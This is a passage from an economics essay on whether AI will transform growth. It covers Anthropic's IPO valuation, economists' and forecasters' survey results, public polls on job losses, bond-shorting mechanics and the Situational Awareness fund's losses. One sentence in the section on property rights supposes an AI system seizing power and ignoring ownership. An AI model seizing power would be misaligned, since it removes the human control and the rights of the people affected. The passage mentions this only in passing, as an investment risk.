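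Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, reached a similar result with a more detailed model. He valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, assuming revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of about 27%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). That would leave a profit of about $200 billion after tax at 25%. He is far from certain about revenue, which he puts between $200 billion and $1.5 trillion.

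To estimate roughly what this would mean for growth, suppose Anthropic has a third of an AI market worth $3 trillion in 2036, and customers produce $2 of extra output for every $1 they spend on AI. The extra output would be $6 trillion, or 5% of today's world GDP of about $120 trillion. Over ten years, that adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, the same as most groups in Halperin's survey expected. The $83 price therefore requires one very successful company in a large new industry, but it doesn't require the economy to grow at 10% a year.

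Anthropic's prospectus describes a much bigger opportunity, valuing the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year based on their wages. If the company's revenue reached a tenth of that in 2036, it would earn about $800 billion after tax at Damodaran's margin. Valued at 25 times profit and discounted at 10% a year, it would be worth nearly $8 trillion today, about five times its value at the offer price. Investors who paid $83 a share must have expected much less than this, or thought it had less than a one-in-five chance of happening.

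But a price is an average over possible futures, so it could still include a smaller chance of transformation. An investor who sees a 10% chance that Anthropic is worth $10 trillion, and otherwise values it at $550 billion, would also pay about $1.5 trillion. Someone who is sure of steady success and has never considered anything more dramatic could pay the same amount, so we can't tell from the price alone which view an investor holds.

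Other analysts disagree about Anthropic's value by a factor of ten. According to Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, the research firm New Constructs argued that a price of $2 trillion would require twice Nvidia's profits by 2035, and that Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion. If that means twice the $120.1 billion annual profit that Gerut (2026) cites for Nvidia, the required profit is about $240 billion, close to the figures above. So New Constructs disagrees with Damodaran more about whether Anthropic can earn that much than about how much the price requires. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that anyone can know, since nobody can forecast the AI industry even five years ahead.

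The shares' first two weeks of trading support his doubts. They rose 17% on the first day and fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above $83, which values the company at around $2.2 trillion and raises every figure in the table by the same proportion. Beliefs about the 2030s are unlikely to have changed that much in so few days.

### Too expensive or too cheap?

The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that share prices looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI producing the expected profits. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the Bank was also worried about debt and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

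High share prices and high capital expenditure aren't independent signs of confidence, which matters to anyone who treats investment as evidence of what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's spending in 2027 partly on promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its data centres. According to Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, Anthropic has infrastructure commitments of about $901 billion and needs both fast-growing revenue and willing investors to meet them. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic. If investors lost faith in Anthropic, it would find those commitments harder to meet, and Amazon would have less reason to build data centres.

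The investor Jeremy Grantham is more certain that shares are in a bubble. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) defines a bubble as a price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation. His firm, GMO, has studied more than 300 bubbles, and prices returned to the old trend after every completed one in a large developed stock market. He expects the same now, although he thinks AI may matter as much as the railways did. In his view, investors hardly ever try to predict important changes and instead assume that current conditions, such as record profits, will last.

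Grantham's definition can't distinguish a bubble from a lasting rise in growth, which would also take prices far above the old trend. He has good historical reasons to think a bubble more likely, but none of his cases involved a technology that might do most human work. The definition is also a poor guide to timing, because US shares already met it in 2021 and, as he acknowledges, have not returned to trend since. In January 2026 he still did not see the usual signs that a bubble was about to end.

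Some investors have argued that AI shares are too cheap. Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) argued in May that AI could earn far more than the software industry's revenue of about $1 trillion a year, because it can also do work that companies now pay lawyers and analysts to do. Anyone who bought at that price has done well. In April, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, gave a median forecast of $643 billion for Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, about half the figure later recorded. But the higher price only shows that other investors became more optimistic. Whether $1 trillion was cheap depends on profits that Anthropic has not yet earned.

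People can look at the same market and disagree so much because small changes in expected growth have large effects on prices. With a dividend yield of 1.06%, the price formula implies a gap between r and g of only 1.06 percentage points. If r stayed the same and investors expected dividends to grow one point a year more slowly, the gap would nearly double and prices would fall by about half. If they expected growth half a point faster, prices would rise by almost 90%. Nobody can forecast growth over several decades that precisely, so neither side can prove its case from prices.

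A fall in AI shares would not show whether AI will transform the economy. According to Damodaran, Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 as OpenAI won market share and some customers switched to cheaper open models. Customers and the economy benefit when the same work costs less, but Anthropic's shareholders do not. If competition keeps lowering the price of AI, investors who bought at $83 could lose most of their money even if AI eventually does most of the world's work.

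## What economists, forecasters and the public expect

Share prices reflect both what investors expect and the return they demand, while surveys can measure expectations directly. The most detailed survey of AI's economic effects ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and Halperin helped conduct it with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey's forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people who predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier contests) and 401 members of the public. Every group's median forecast for annual economic growth up to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%.

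### Three versions of 2030

Participants first estimated how far AI would advance by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can review research literature at the level of a capable PhD student, handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

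AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do but not how many companies used it, so participants had to judge how quickly companies would adopt it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario about 13% and the public gave it 18%. The table shows each group's median forecasts, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming rapid AI progress.

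| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in the late 2040s | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
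| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Growth of 2.5% is slightly higher than most professional forecasters expect. Karger and colleagues collected nine other forecasts from government agencies, banks and others, and eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Economists who assumed slow AI progress also forecast 2.0%, so they seem to expect AI to add about half a percentage point.

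More surprisingly, economists expect little from rapid AI progress. They forecast that it would make the economy only 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast, even though AI would have surpassed people at most tasks twenty years earlier. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula gives a gain of a little under a fifth when AI does unlimited cognitive work and the workers it replaces stay idle, but the rapid scenario also includes capable robots. Economists must therefore expect either weak links to limit growth severely or adoption to be very slow. They mentioned slow adoption most often.

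Economists expect the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from about 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. If progress is slow, they expect it to fall to 59.2%, mostly because the population is ageing. The difference between the two forecasts is 4.2% of adults, or roughly 10 million people. With rapid progress, the unemployment rate would still be only 6%, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The richest tenth of households would hold 80% of wealth, up from 71% in 2023 and a share they last had in 1939.

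Economists also expect typical households to gain much less than the country as a whole. If AI progresses rapidly, they forecast that median household income will reach $100,000 in 2050 after inflation, 24% more than in 2023, while total output more than doubles. Population growth explains some of the gap, and so does their forecast that workers' share of output will fall from 55% to 45%. The rest of the gap must go to high earners, unless economists answered each question separately without checking that their answers were consistent. Maresca's theory that bondholders could miss an AI boom requires gains about as uneven as these forecasts imply.

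The uncertainty around these medians is large. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist sees a 10% chance that growth will be below 1% in the late 2040s and a 10% chance that it will be above 7%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary of the results, gives a range of 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force. Even the optimistic end of the growth range is far below 30%.

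### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. About 79% of it comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario for AI progress, and 5% from each one's uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Another 16% comes from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios are.

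This comparison is among individual economists, not between economists and the AI industry. Forecasts vary more within each of the four groups than typical forecasts vary between them.

Another reason the 0.3% is small is that these economists think rapid AI progress would raise growth only a little. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, roughly the range of the middle half of the sample. If rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their forecasts, averaged over whether it happens or not, differ by only 0.13 points. If it would raise growth from 2% to 30%, they differ by 3.6 points. People who expect capable AI to cause explosive growth therefore have good reason to argue about when it will arrive, even if most economists do not.

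The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about AI's abilities as disagreement about its effects. This is unlikely to reverse the result, because economists' median growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Participants may also have imagined different versions of the same scenario. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

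### Problems with the scenarios and the samples

The scenarios stop in 2030, but many of the questions are about 2050. Someone who assumes AI stops improving in 2030 will make a very different forecast from someone who assumes another twenty years of progress, even if both start from the rapid scenario. One of the superforecasters, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, says in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the scenario hardly mattered to their forecast, because they expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s in both the moderate and rapid scenarios. In a similar survey in February 2026, this forecaster predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, about thirteen times the superforecasters' median.

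The same blogger objects to separating what AI can do from how fast companies adopt it, because capable AI could start its own companies. This objection matters most for 2050, since few people expect AI-run companies to make up much of the economy by 2030.

Other criticisms are about the survey's wording. *Groupthink*, a blog post that its author drafted with AI help, argues that AI that can review literature like a PhD student is hardly slow progress. It also points out that the survey asked people to predict how a panel of experts would classify AI in 2030, which is harder than saying what they themselves expect.

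Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The Bayesian Investor blogger suspects that the AI company employees who had time for it were those seeing the least impact from AI. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel prize winners. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists whose experience levels and regions were underrepresented, and the results hardly changed. But this weighting can't correct for any difference in beliefs about AI between those who answered and those who declined.

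The public sample is even weaker. Karger and colleagues recruited it through an online platform, paid participants $30 or $40 for the whole survey and did not adjust the results to match the population. Only 261 of the 401 people contributed to the growth medians. The survey also displayed past growth prominently, so someone who had never thought about growth in 2030 could give a plausible answer by copying the latest figure. The public's forecast of 2.4% up to 2030 equals the recent average, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied too much on the displayed figures.

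### Economists' panels and the heads of AI laboratories

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls well-known economists, who are almost absent from Karger and colleagues' sample. It asked them whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the next ten years. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that, weighted by confidence, 46% of the American panel agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European panel's answers were almost the same, with 44% agreeing and 50% uncertain.

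These answers are consistent with very different growth forecasts. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines a "substantial" effect as one large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour involved. An economist who expects an extra half a percentage point of growth and one who expects an extra ten points could both agree that the effect is substantial.

After the Citrini memo unsettled share prices, the centre asked its finance panel about one part of the scenario, in which an AI productivity boom in services substantially lowers the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees. 10% agreed that this would happen, 29% disagreed and 61% were uncertain, according to the Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Panel member Anil Kashyap thought the memo assumed that large organisations could change much faster than they do.

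In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would exist before 2028, according to Digg. Legg's term means an AI with roughly the cognitive abilities of an ordinary person, which is a lower standard than Hassabis's. By comparison, the median AI researcher in a large survey published in 2024 expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2047.

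Neither man was forecasting growth. Legg co-wrote *Organizing Intelligence* with economists, and its model implies that AI with only average human skill and coordination would lower specialists' wages without eliminating their jobs. He could therefore be right about 2028 even if growth stays near 2.5% in 2030, as economists expect.

### Expecting job losses and worrying about them

The growth forecasts from Karger and colleagues' public sample suggest little alarm, but 57% of that sample wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job, compared with 14% of the economists. Polls also find that most Americans expect AI to harm employment. In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults, and 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly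 wary of AI*).

In May, 68% of 1,000 Americans surveyed agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years, according to Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026). But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and only 26% agreed strongly.

None of these polls asked how many jobs would disappear, so someone who expects employment to fall by 1% would give the same answer, "fewer jobs", as someone who expects it to fall by half. The only comparable numbers from the public are in Karger and colleagues' survey, where the median person expected the labour force to shrink from 62.6% of adults to 60% by 2050, a smaller fall than economists expected. A large majority of the public can therefore expect job losses without expecting AI to transform the economy.

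Expecting job losses is also different from worrying about AI. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 52% in 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who expected fewer jobs rose by seven points. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 56% to 47% over those two years, while slightly more of them came to expect job losses. Among adults under 30, both measures rose, with concern going from 39% to 55% and the share expecting fewer jobs from 61% to 73%.

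Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In February 2026, 40% thought AI would have a negative effect on society over twenty years and 16% a positive one. Only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*. When Pew asked a similar question in 2024, 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public (The Next Web, 2026).

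The gap is wider for jobs. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) used two rounds of extra questions in the New York Fed's monthly household survey. In December 2025, 10% of workers worried about losing their own job to AI, twice the share a year earlier, but 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. Among workers in trade, manufacturing and transport, 65% expected this and only 3% worried about their own job.

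Workers can expect layoffs in their industry and feel safe in their own jobs without wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one in twenty jobs in an industry, all its workers could correctly predict layoffs and 95% could correctly feel safe. The two questions also measure different things, worry and expected change. Someone close to retirement might expect to be replaced and not mind.

Workers' fear of losing their jobs also seems to depend on their experience with AI. About 6% of those who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive feared for their jobs, and about the same share of those who strongly disagreed did. The share was 21% among those who neither agreed nor disagreed. Bracha, Hagler and Tang suggest that the workers who strongly agreed have learned to use AI well, while those who strongly disagreed probably have jobs that AI doesn't suit. They suggest that the middle group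 has handed some tasks to AI without getting more done.

Answers to the New York Fed's regular survey questions, which do not mention AI, also show rising concern about unemployment. In October 2026 the average household put the chance of higher unemployment a year later at 45.3%, the highest since April 2020, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Households Put 45.3% Odds on Rising Unemployment, Highest Since April 2020* (2026). But Derby (2026), in *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*, reports that households also thought they were more likely to find a new job if they lost their current one. These answers could reflect higher interest rates or the war with Iran as easily as AI.

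### Whether people act on what they expect

How people use their money is stronger evidence of their expectations than their survey answers, and it also affects interest rates. In theory, people should save less if they expect AI to make them richer and more if they fear for their jobs.

The best evidence fits neither prediction well. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) used the same household survey in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*. They found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year. Workers who thought AI would make them more productive were less likely than others to expect this.

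Money problems probably explain part of the result. Among workers who could no longer afford what they had bought a year earlier, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could. When Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler controlled for this, the effect of AI worries became smaller and less certain. Someone who expects to lose their job within months may also plan to live on savings, which would lower their saving rate even if they were no less cautious.

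The survey covers about 1,300 household heads at a time, some of whom do not work, so each round includes at most about 130 workers who fear for their jobs. It also asks about plans for a single year, not what people actually saved. These results give reason to doubt that ordinary households are already saving more because of AI. They are much weaker evidence about bond prices, because a small number of wealthy households and institutions own most bonds.

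The share of workers who feared losing their job or taking a pay cut, or who were considering other work and did not think they could adapt to AI, rose from 11% to 18% in a year. Workers who felt AI had made them much more productive were more likely than others to say they would ask for a raise. Neither finding shows that people have changed careers or chosen a different degree. *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* (Athreya, 2026) summarises New York Fed surveys in which businesses mostly planned to retrain workers instead of dismissing them.

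Athreya also cites a 2024 finding that people who had been exposed to generative AI tools expected fewer jobs and more inequality. But people who try new tools may differ from others in their work and education, so using AI may not have changed their minds. A better test would give AI forecasts to a random half of a sample and compare how much the two halves expected to save or study. Karger and colleagues came fairly close to this test for growth by asking people to suppose that AI would advance rapidly. Under that scenario, the median economist raised the growth forecast for 2030 by 0.8 percentage points.

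### How accurate earlier forecasts were

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

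| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
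| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Date when AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both test scores, so the typical forecaster's errors were larger than those in the table. He did better on the length of tasks, predicting six hours. But he may have been too optimistic about revenue, which he forecast would reach $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

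Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in a survey about progress during 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research within about two years, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised this to 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

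Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. But optimists and skeptics mostly agreed about 2026, so this result is little help in judging who will be right about 2035.

Economists can underestimate how well AI will score on tests and still forecast economic growth accurately. Those in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. If they had been certain of it, their answers imply they would have forecast growth of about 3.3% up to 2030, less than a percentage point above their actual forecast. Their forecast could be off by ten or twenty points only if they were wrong about the effect of capable AI on the economy, which test scores don't measure.

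Errors about revenue and use are more informative, because both measure adoption, and slow adoption is economists' main reason for expecting modest growth. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic earned twice the $90 billion that superforecasters expected, the extra revenue would equal only 0.3% of US GDP. But adoption may be moving faster than economists think. They expected people to use AI in about 10% of their working hours by 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024. If Todd's estimate of 5.7% for the end of 2025 measures the same thing, the share would reach 10% by about 2028 without speeding up.

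Greater use of AI does not necessarily raise output much, as the gap between code written and software released shows. Forecasters also seem able to change their views on AI without changing their views on growth. In February 2026, a separate panel regularly surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave rapid AI progress a higher chance than Karger and colleagues' participants had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

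## Why markets and the public might misjudge AI

Modest forecasts and low bond yields may turn out to be right. But if growth becomes explosive within twenty years, nearly all investors and forecasters will have been badly wrong. Prices can stay wrong for that long only if many people misjudge AI and something stops better-informed traders from correcting the error through profitable trades.

### Betting against a thirty-year bond

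The most direct bet on explosive growth is that long-term real yields will rise. A trader borrows a bond, sells it and hopes to buy it back later for less, which is called short selling. The thirty-year bond in the earlier example pays $100 after inflation and costs $40.66 at a yield of 3%. If the yield jumps to 5% the day after she sells, the price falls to

$100 × e^(−30 × 0.05) = $22.31

She buys the bond back and keeps $18.35, or 45% of the original price.

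Waiting reduces the profit. If the yield stays at 3%, the bond she owes gains 3% a year as its payment gets closer. If the cash from the sale earns only 2% after the fee for borrowing the bond, she loses about 1% a year until yields rise.

| What happens to the yield | Gain or loss as a share of the original price |
|---|---|
| Rises to 5% at once | +45% |
| Stays at 3% for five years, then rises to 5% | +40% |
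| Stays at 3% for ten years, then rises to 5% | +32% |
| Stays at 3% for ten years, and she gives up | −13% |
| Falls to 2% at once | −35% |

The last row is the most dangerous. Her broker requires a deposit against losses and demands more money if the bond's price rises (a margin call). If she has only 30% of the bond's price available, a fall in the yield to 2% ends the bet, even if growth explodes a few years later. Yields can also move against her for a long time. The thirty-year real yield fell by about five percentage points between January 2000 and December 2021, while the internet spread to almost everyone.

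She also needs other investors to start to agree with her. In the earlier bond table, the yield reaches 5% only when investors put the chance of a boom at nearly 50%. If they raise their estimate from zero to 10%, she makes about 10%.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1997 why this problem is worse for professionals, who mostly trade with other people's money. When a mispricing grows, the fund betting against it loses money, and its clients cannot tell whether the manager is early or wrong. Some withdraw their money, so the fund has to shrink its bet just when it is most attractive.

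Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a trader might have to close the position too early, but doubt that this risk could keep such a large mispricing from being corrected. Their estimate of $1 trillion assumes that privately held Treasury bonds, then worth $17 trillion, lose about 4% of their value for each percentage point that yields rise. A three-point rise would cost bondholders about $2 trillion, just over half of it on bonds with more than ten years to maturity. But that total covers all bondholders, and a trader could profit only from the losses on bonds she had managed to sell short.

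A better reply to Shleifer and Vishny is that existing bondholders can correct a bond's price without short selling. Anyone who owns long-term bonds and expects a boom can sell them and buy short-term bonds, without borrowing or facing a margin call. Limits on short selling can explain why a few well-informed traders fail to move the price, but the large institutions that own these bonds must also be unconvinced that a boom is coming.

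Anyone who followed Chow and colleagues' suggestion at the end of 2022 would have made money. The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% then to close to 3% by August 2026, and a thirty-year zero-coupon bond sold at the start would have lost about a quarter of its value after inflation. But ING's strategists attributed only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, so the profit may have come mainly from inflation and government deficits.

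### A fund that ran out of time

The hedge fund Situational Awareness is a recent example of these limits, although it traded shares instead of bonds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024 after publishing a series of essays that predicted very fast AI progress. Baijal's *The Situational Awareness Collapse* reports that the fund had about $45 billion in early July 2026. The fund had bought shares in companies that supply AI data centres and shorted software companies that AI might replace.

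The fund had reportedly borrowed enough to hold positions worth up to four times its investors' money. At that ratio, a 17% loss on the positions costs investors 67%. When AI shares fell in July, the short positions lost money too, because both halves of the portfolio depended on enthusiasm for AI. On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that lower prices were an attractive opportunity and asked for more capital. Within days he faced margin calls and had sold most of the fund's listed shares to Ken Griffin's firm, Citadel, at a discount. The fund lost 67% that month. "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us," he told investors, according to Sen and Saini of Reuters.

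Share prices moved sharply over the same days. SK Hynix, a chipmaker and one of the fund's main holdings, fell 14.7% on 28 July, and two days later the chipmakers Micron and AMD rose 8.4% and 7.3% in early trading, according to The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses*. Strong results from Microsoft helped the recovery, but Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributes much of the rally to the news that a forced seller had left the market. Streetwise Professor, a finance blog, compares the episode to the 1998 collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, another fund so large that its own sales pushed prices against it. For a few days, the fund's debts probably affected AI share prices as much as investors' beliefs about AI did.

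Other informed investors also pulled back. Jane Street, the trading firm, had invested early in Anthropic and CoreWeave and owned a stake in Situational Awareness. According to Fortune (2026), it told lenders that it had closed out much of its risk in the areas where it lost money in July and had reduced risk elsewhere. Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts this kind of retreat. But Citadel had the money to buy when Aschenbrenner had to sell, so a forced sale need not leave a price wrong for long if another investor with capital thinks the shares are underpriced.

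### When winning is worth little

A trader may also decline to bet on a boom because she would win when money is of little use to her. Suppose the market lets her risk $1 to win $9 if a boom happens, and she thinks the chance is 50%. She expects to make $4 on average. But if the boom makes her ten times richer anyway, each dollar she wins is worth a tenth as much to her (with γ at 1). The winnings then count as only 0.5 × $9 × 0.1, or $0.45, against an expected loss of $0.50, so she refuses the bet.

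This explanation only works for very large booms. If the boom merely doubled her income, her winnings would count as $2.25 and she would take the bet. Someone who expected to lose her job to AI would have even more reason to bet, because she would need the money. If traders decline for this reason, the price isn't mistaken even though it gives a boom less weight than its probability, as prices normally do with good times.

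Someone who shorts bonds because they expect extinction may not live to collect the profit. They can still profit if investors become frightened and yields rise first, so the problem arises only if extinction comes before markets react. Chow and colleagues point out that anyone who refuses the bet for this reason has to believe both that AI will take over very suddenly and that markets will fail to anticipate it.

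They also describe how someone could profit even if markets never react, by borrowing and spending now. Someone who sees a 50% chance of human extinction within a year and can borrow $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5. A charity with the same beliefs could borrow to pay for AI safety research. In practice, few people can borrow for decades at close to the government's interest rate. But rich people who fear extinction can sell their bonds and spend the money instead, which would push yields up.

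Property rights might not survive either. A government facing mass unemployment could tax away AI profits, or an AI system that seized power could ignore ownership. Such fears should reduce what investors will pay for AI shares, but they don't explain low bond yields well, because lenders who doubt they will be repaid ask for more interest.

### Gains that investors cannot buy

Share prices might understate what AI is worth because most investors cannot buy the assets that will gain most, such as the founders' stakes in Chen's model. Anthropic's listing weakens this argument, since anyone can now own part of a leading AI developer. But the offering was small, and earlier owners had already made most of the gain as the company's value rose to $1.5 trillion. One of those owners was Situational Awareness, whose largest private investment before the listing was Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's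 *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

Customers may gain much more from AI than shareholders do. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. If AI companies kept the same share, AI worth $9 trillion a year would earn them about $200 billion a year, close to the yearly profit that Anthropic alone needs to justify its offer price. Nordhaus's average covers technologies that competitors could eventually copy, and AI companies might keep a larger or smaller share. If they keep little, share prices can reflect future profits accurately but provide almost no information about living standards.

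None of this prevents anyone from trading government bonds. Ordinary savers can buy funds that gain when long-term Treasury bonds fall in price, and Chow and colleagues list several. Unequal access to AI companies may change who gets rich and thereby affect interest rates, as in Maresca's 2026 model, but investors who expect a boom can still sell their bonds.

### Exponential growth and unfamiliar events

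People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested this in 1975 with invented pollution figures that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. At that rate, the figure would be about 22,000 five years later. In such tests, it was common for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Neither explaining exponential growth nor everyday experience of it improved their estimates.

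Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about compound interest. In their 2016 paper, about a third behaved as if they ignored compounding completely. If income grew 30% a year, someone who ignored compounding would expect it to quadruple in ten years, but it would reach almost 14 times its starting level. People who made larger errors had saved less. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and two colleagues found that Americans thought of the spread of COVID-19 as roughly linear, and that warning them about this mistake improved their estimates.

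This bias could help explain why the public underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did, as Todd found. It is a less convincing explanation of bond prices, because professional investors calculate compound returns with software. The bias also concerns growth that is already under way. The power of AI systems has grown exponentially while the economy has kept growing at about 2% a year, and the dispute is about whether AI will change that rate. Calculating compound growth correctly doesn't resolve that dispute. Extrapolating can also be a mistake, because exponential growth eventually slows, as it did with each wave of COVID-19.

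People may also misjudge AI because they rely on their experience with versions they tried years ago, or with a free chatbot when companies are using agents. Acemoglu's forecast, for example, relied on experiments with early chatbots. But Karger and colleagues' survey largely removed this problem by asking economists to suppose that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030. The economists still forecast growth of only 3.3%. Unless they failed to take the description seriously, knowing more about today's AI would not change their forecasts much.

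Events without precedent are harder to imagine. Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues showed in 2004 that people who learn about risks from experience give rare events too little weight, often because they have never seen one. People who read a description of the risks tend to give rare events too much weight. So investors who have only known 2% growth may neglect the chance of a boom, while a vivid story, such as Citrini's memo about 2028, may lead them to give too much weight to the events it describes. Nothing in this research suggests that the two errors cancel out, or that the first is larger for AI.

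### Careers, consensus and sales

Professional forecasters have often missed sudden changes. Prakash Loungani found in 2001 that, of the 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s, private forecasters had predicted only two a year ahead. One reason may be that forecasters want to protect their reputations. John Maynard Keynes wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth along with everybody else will not lose her job if growth turns out to be 12%.

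Owen Lamont found in 2002 that forecasters made more radical forecasts as they became older and better established, which suggests that younger ones had been staying close to the consensus to protect their careers. But the radical forecasts were less accurate on average, so caution had also made the younger forecasters more accurate. Some forecasters also gain from standing out. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum showed in 1999 that those whose pay depended most on publicity strayed furthest from the consensus.

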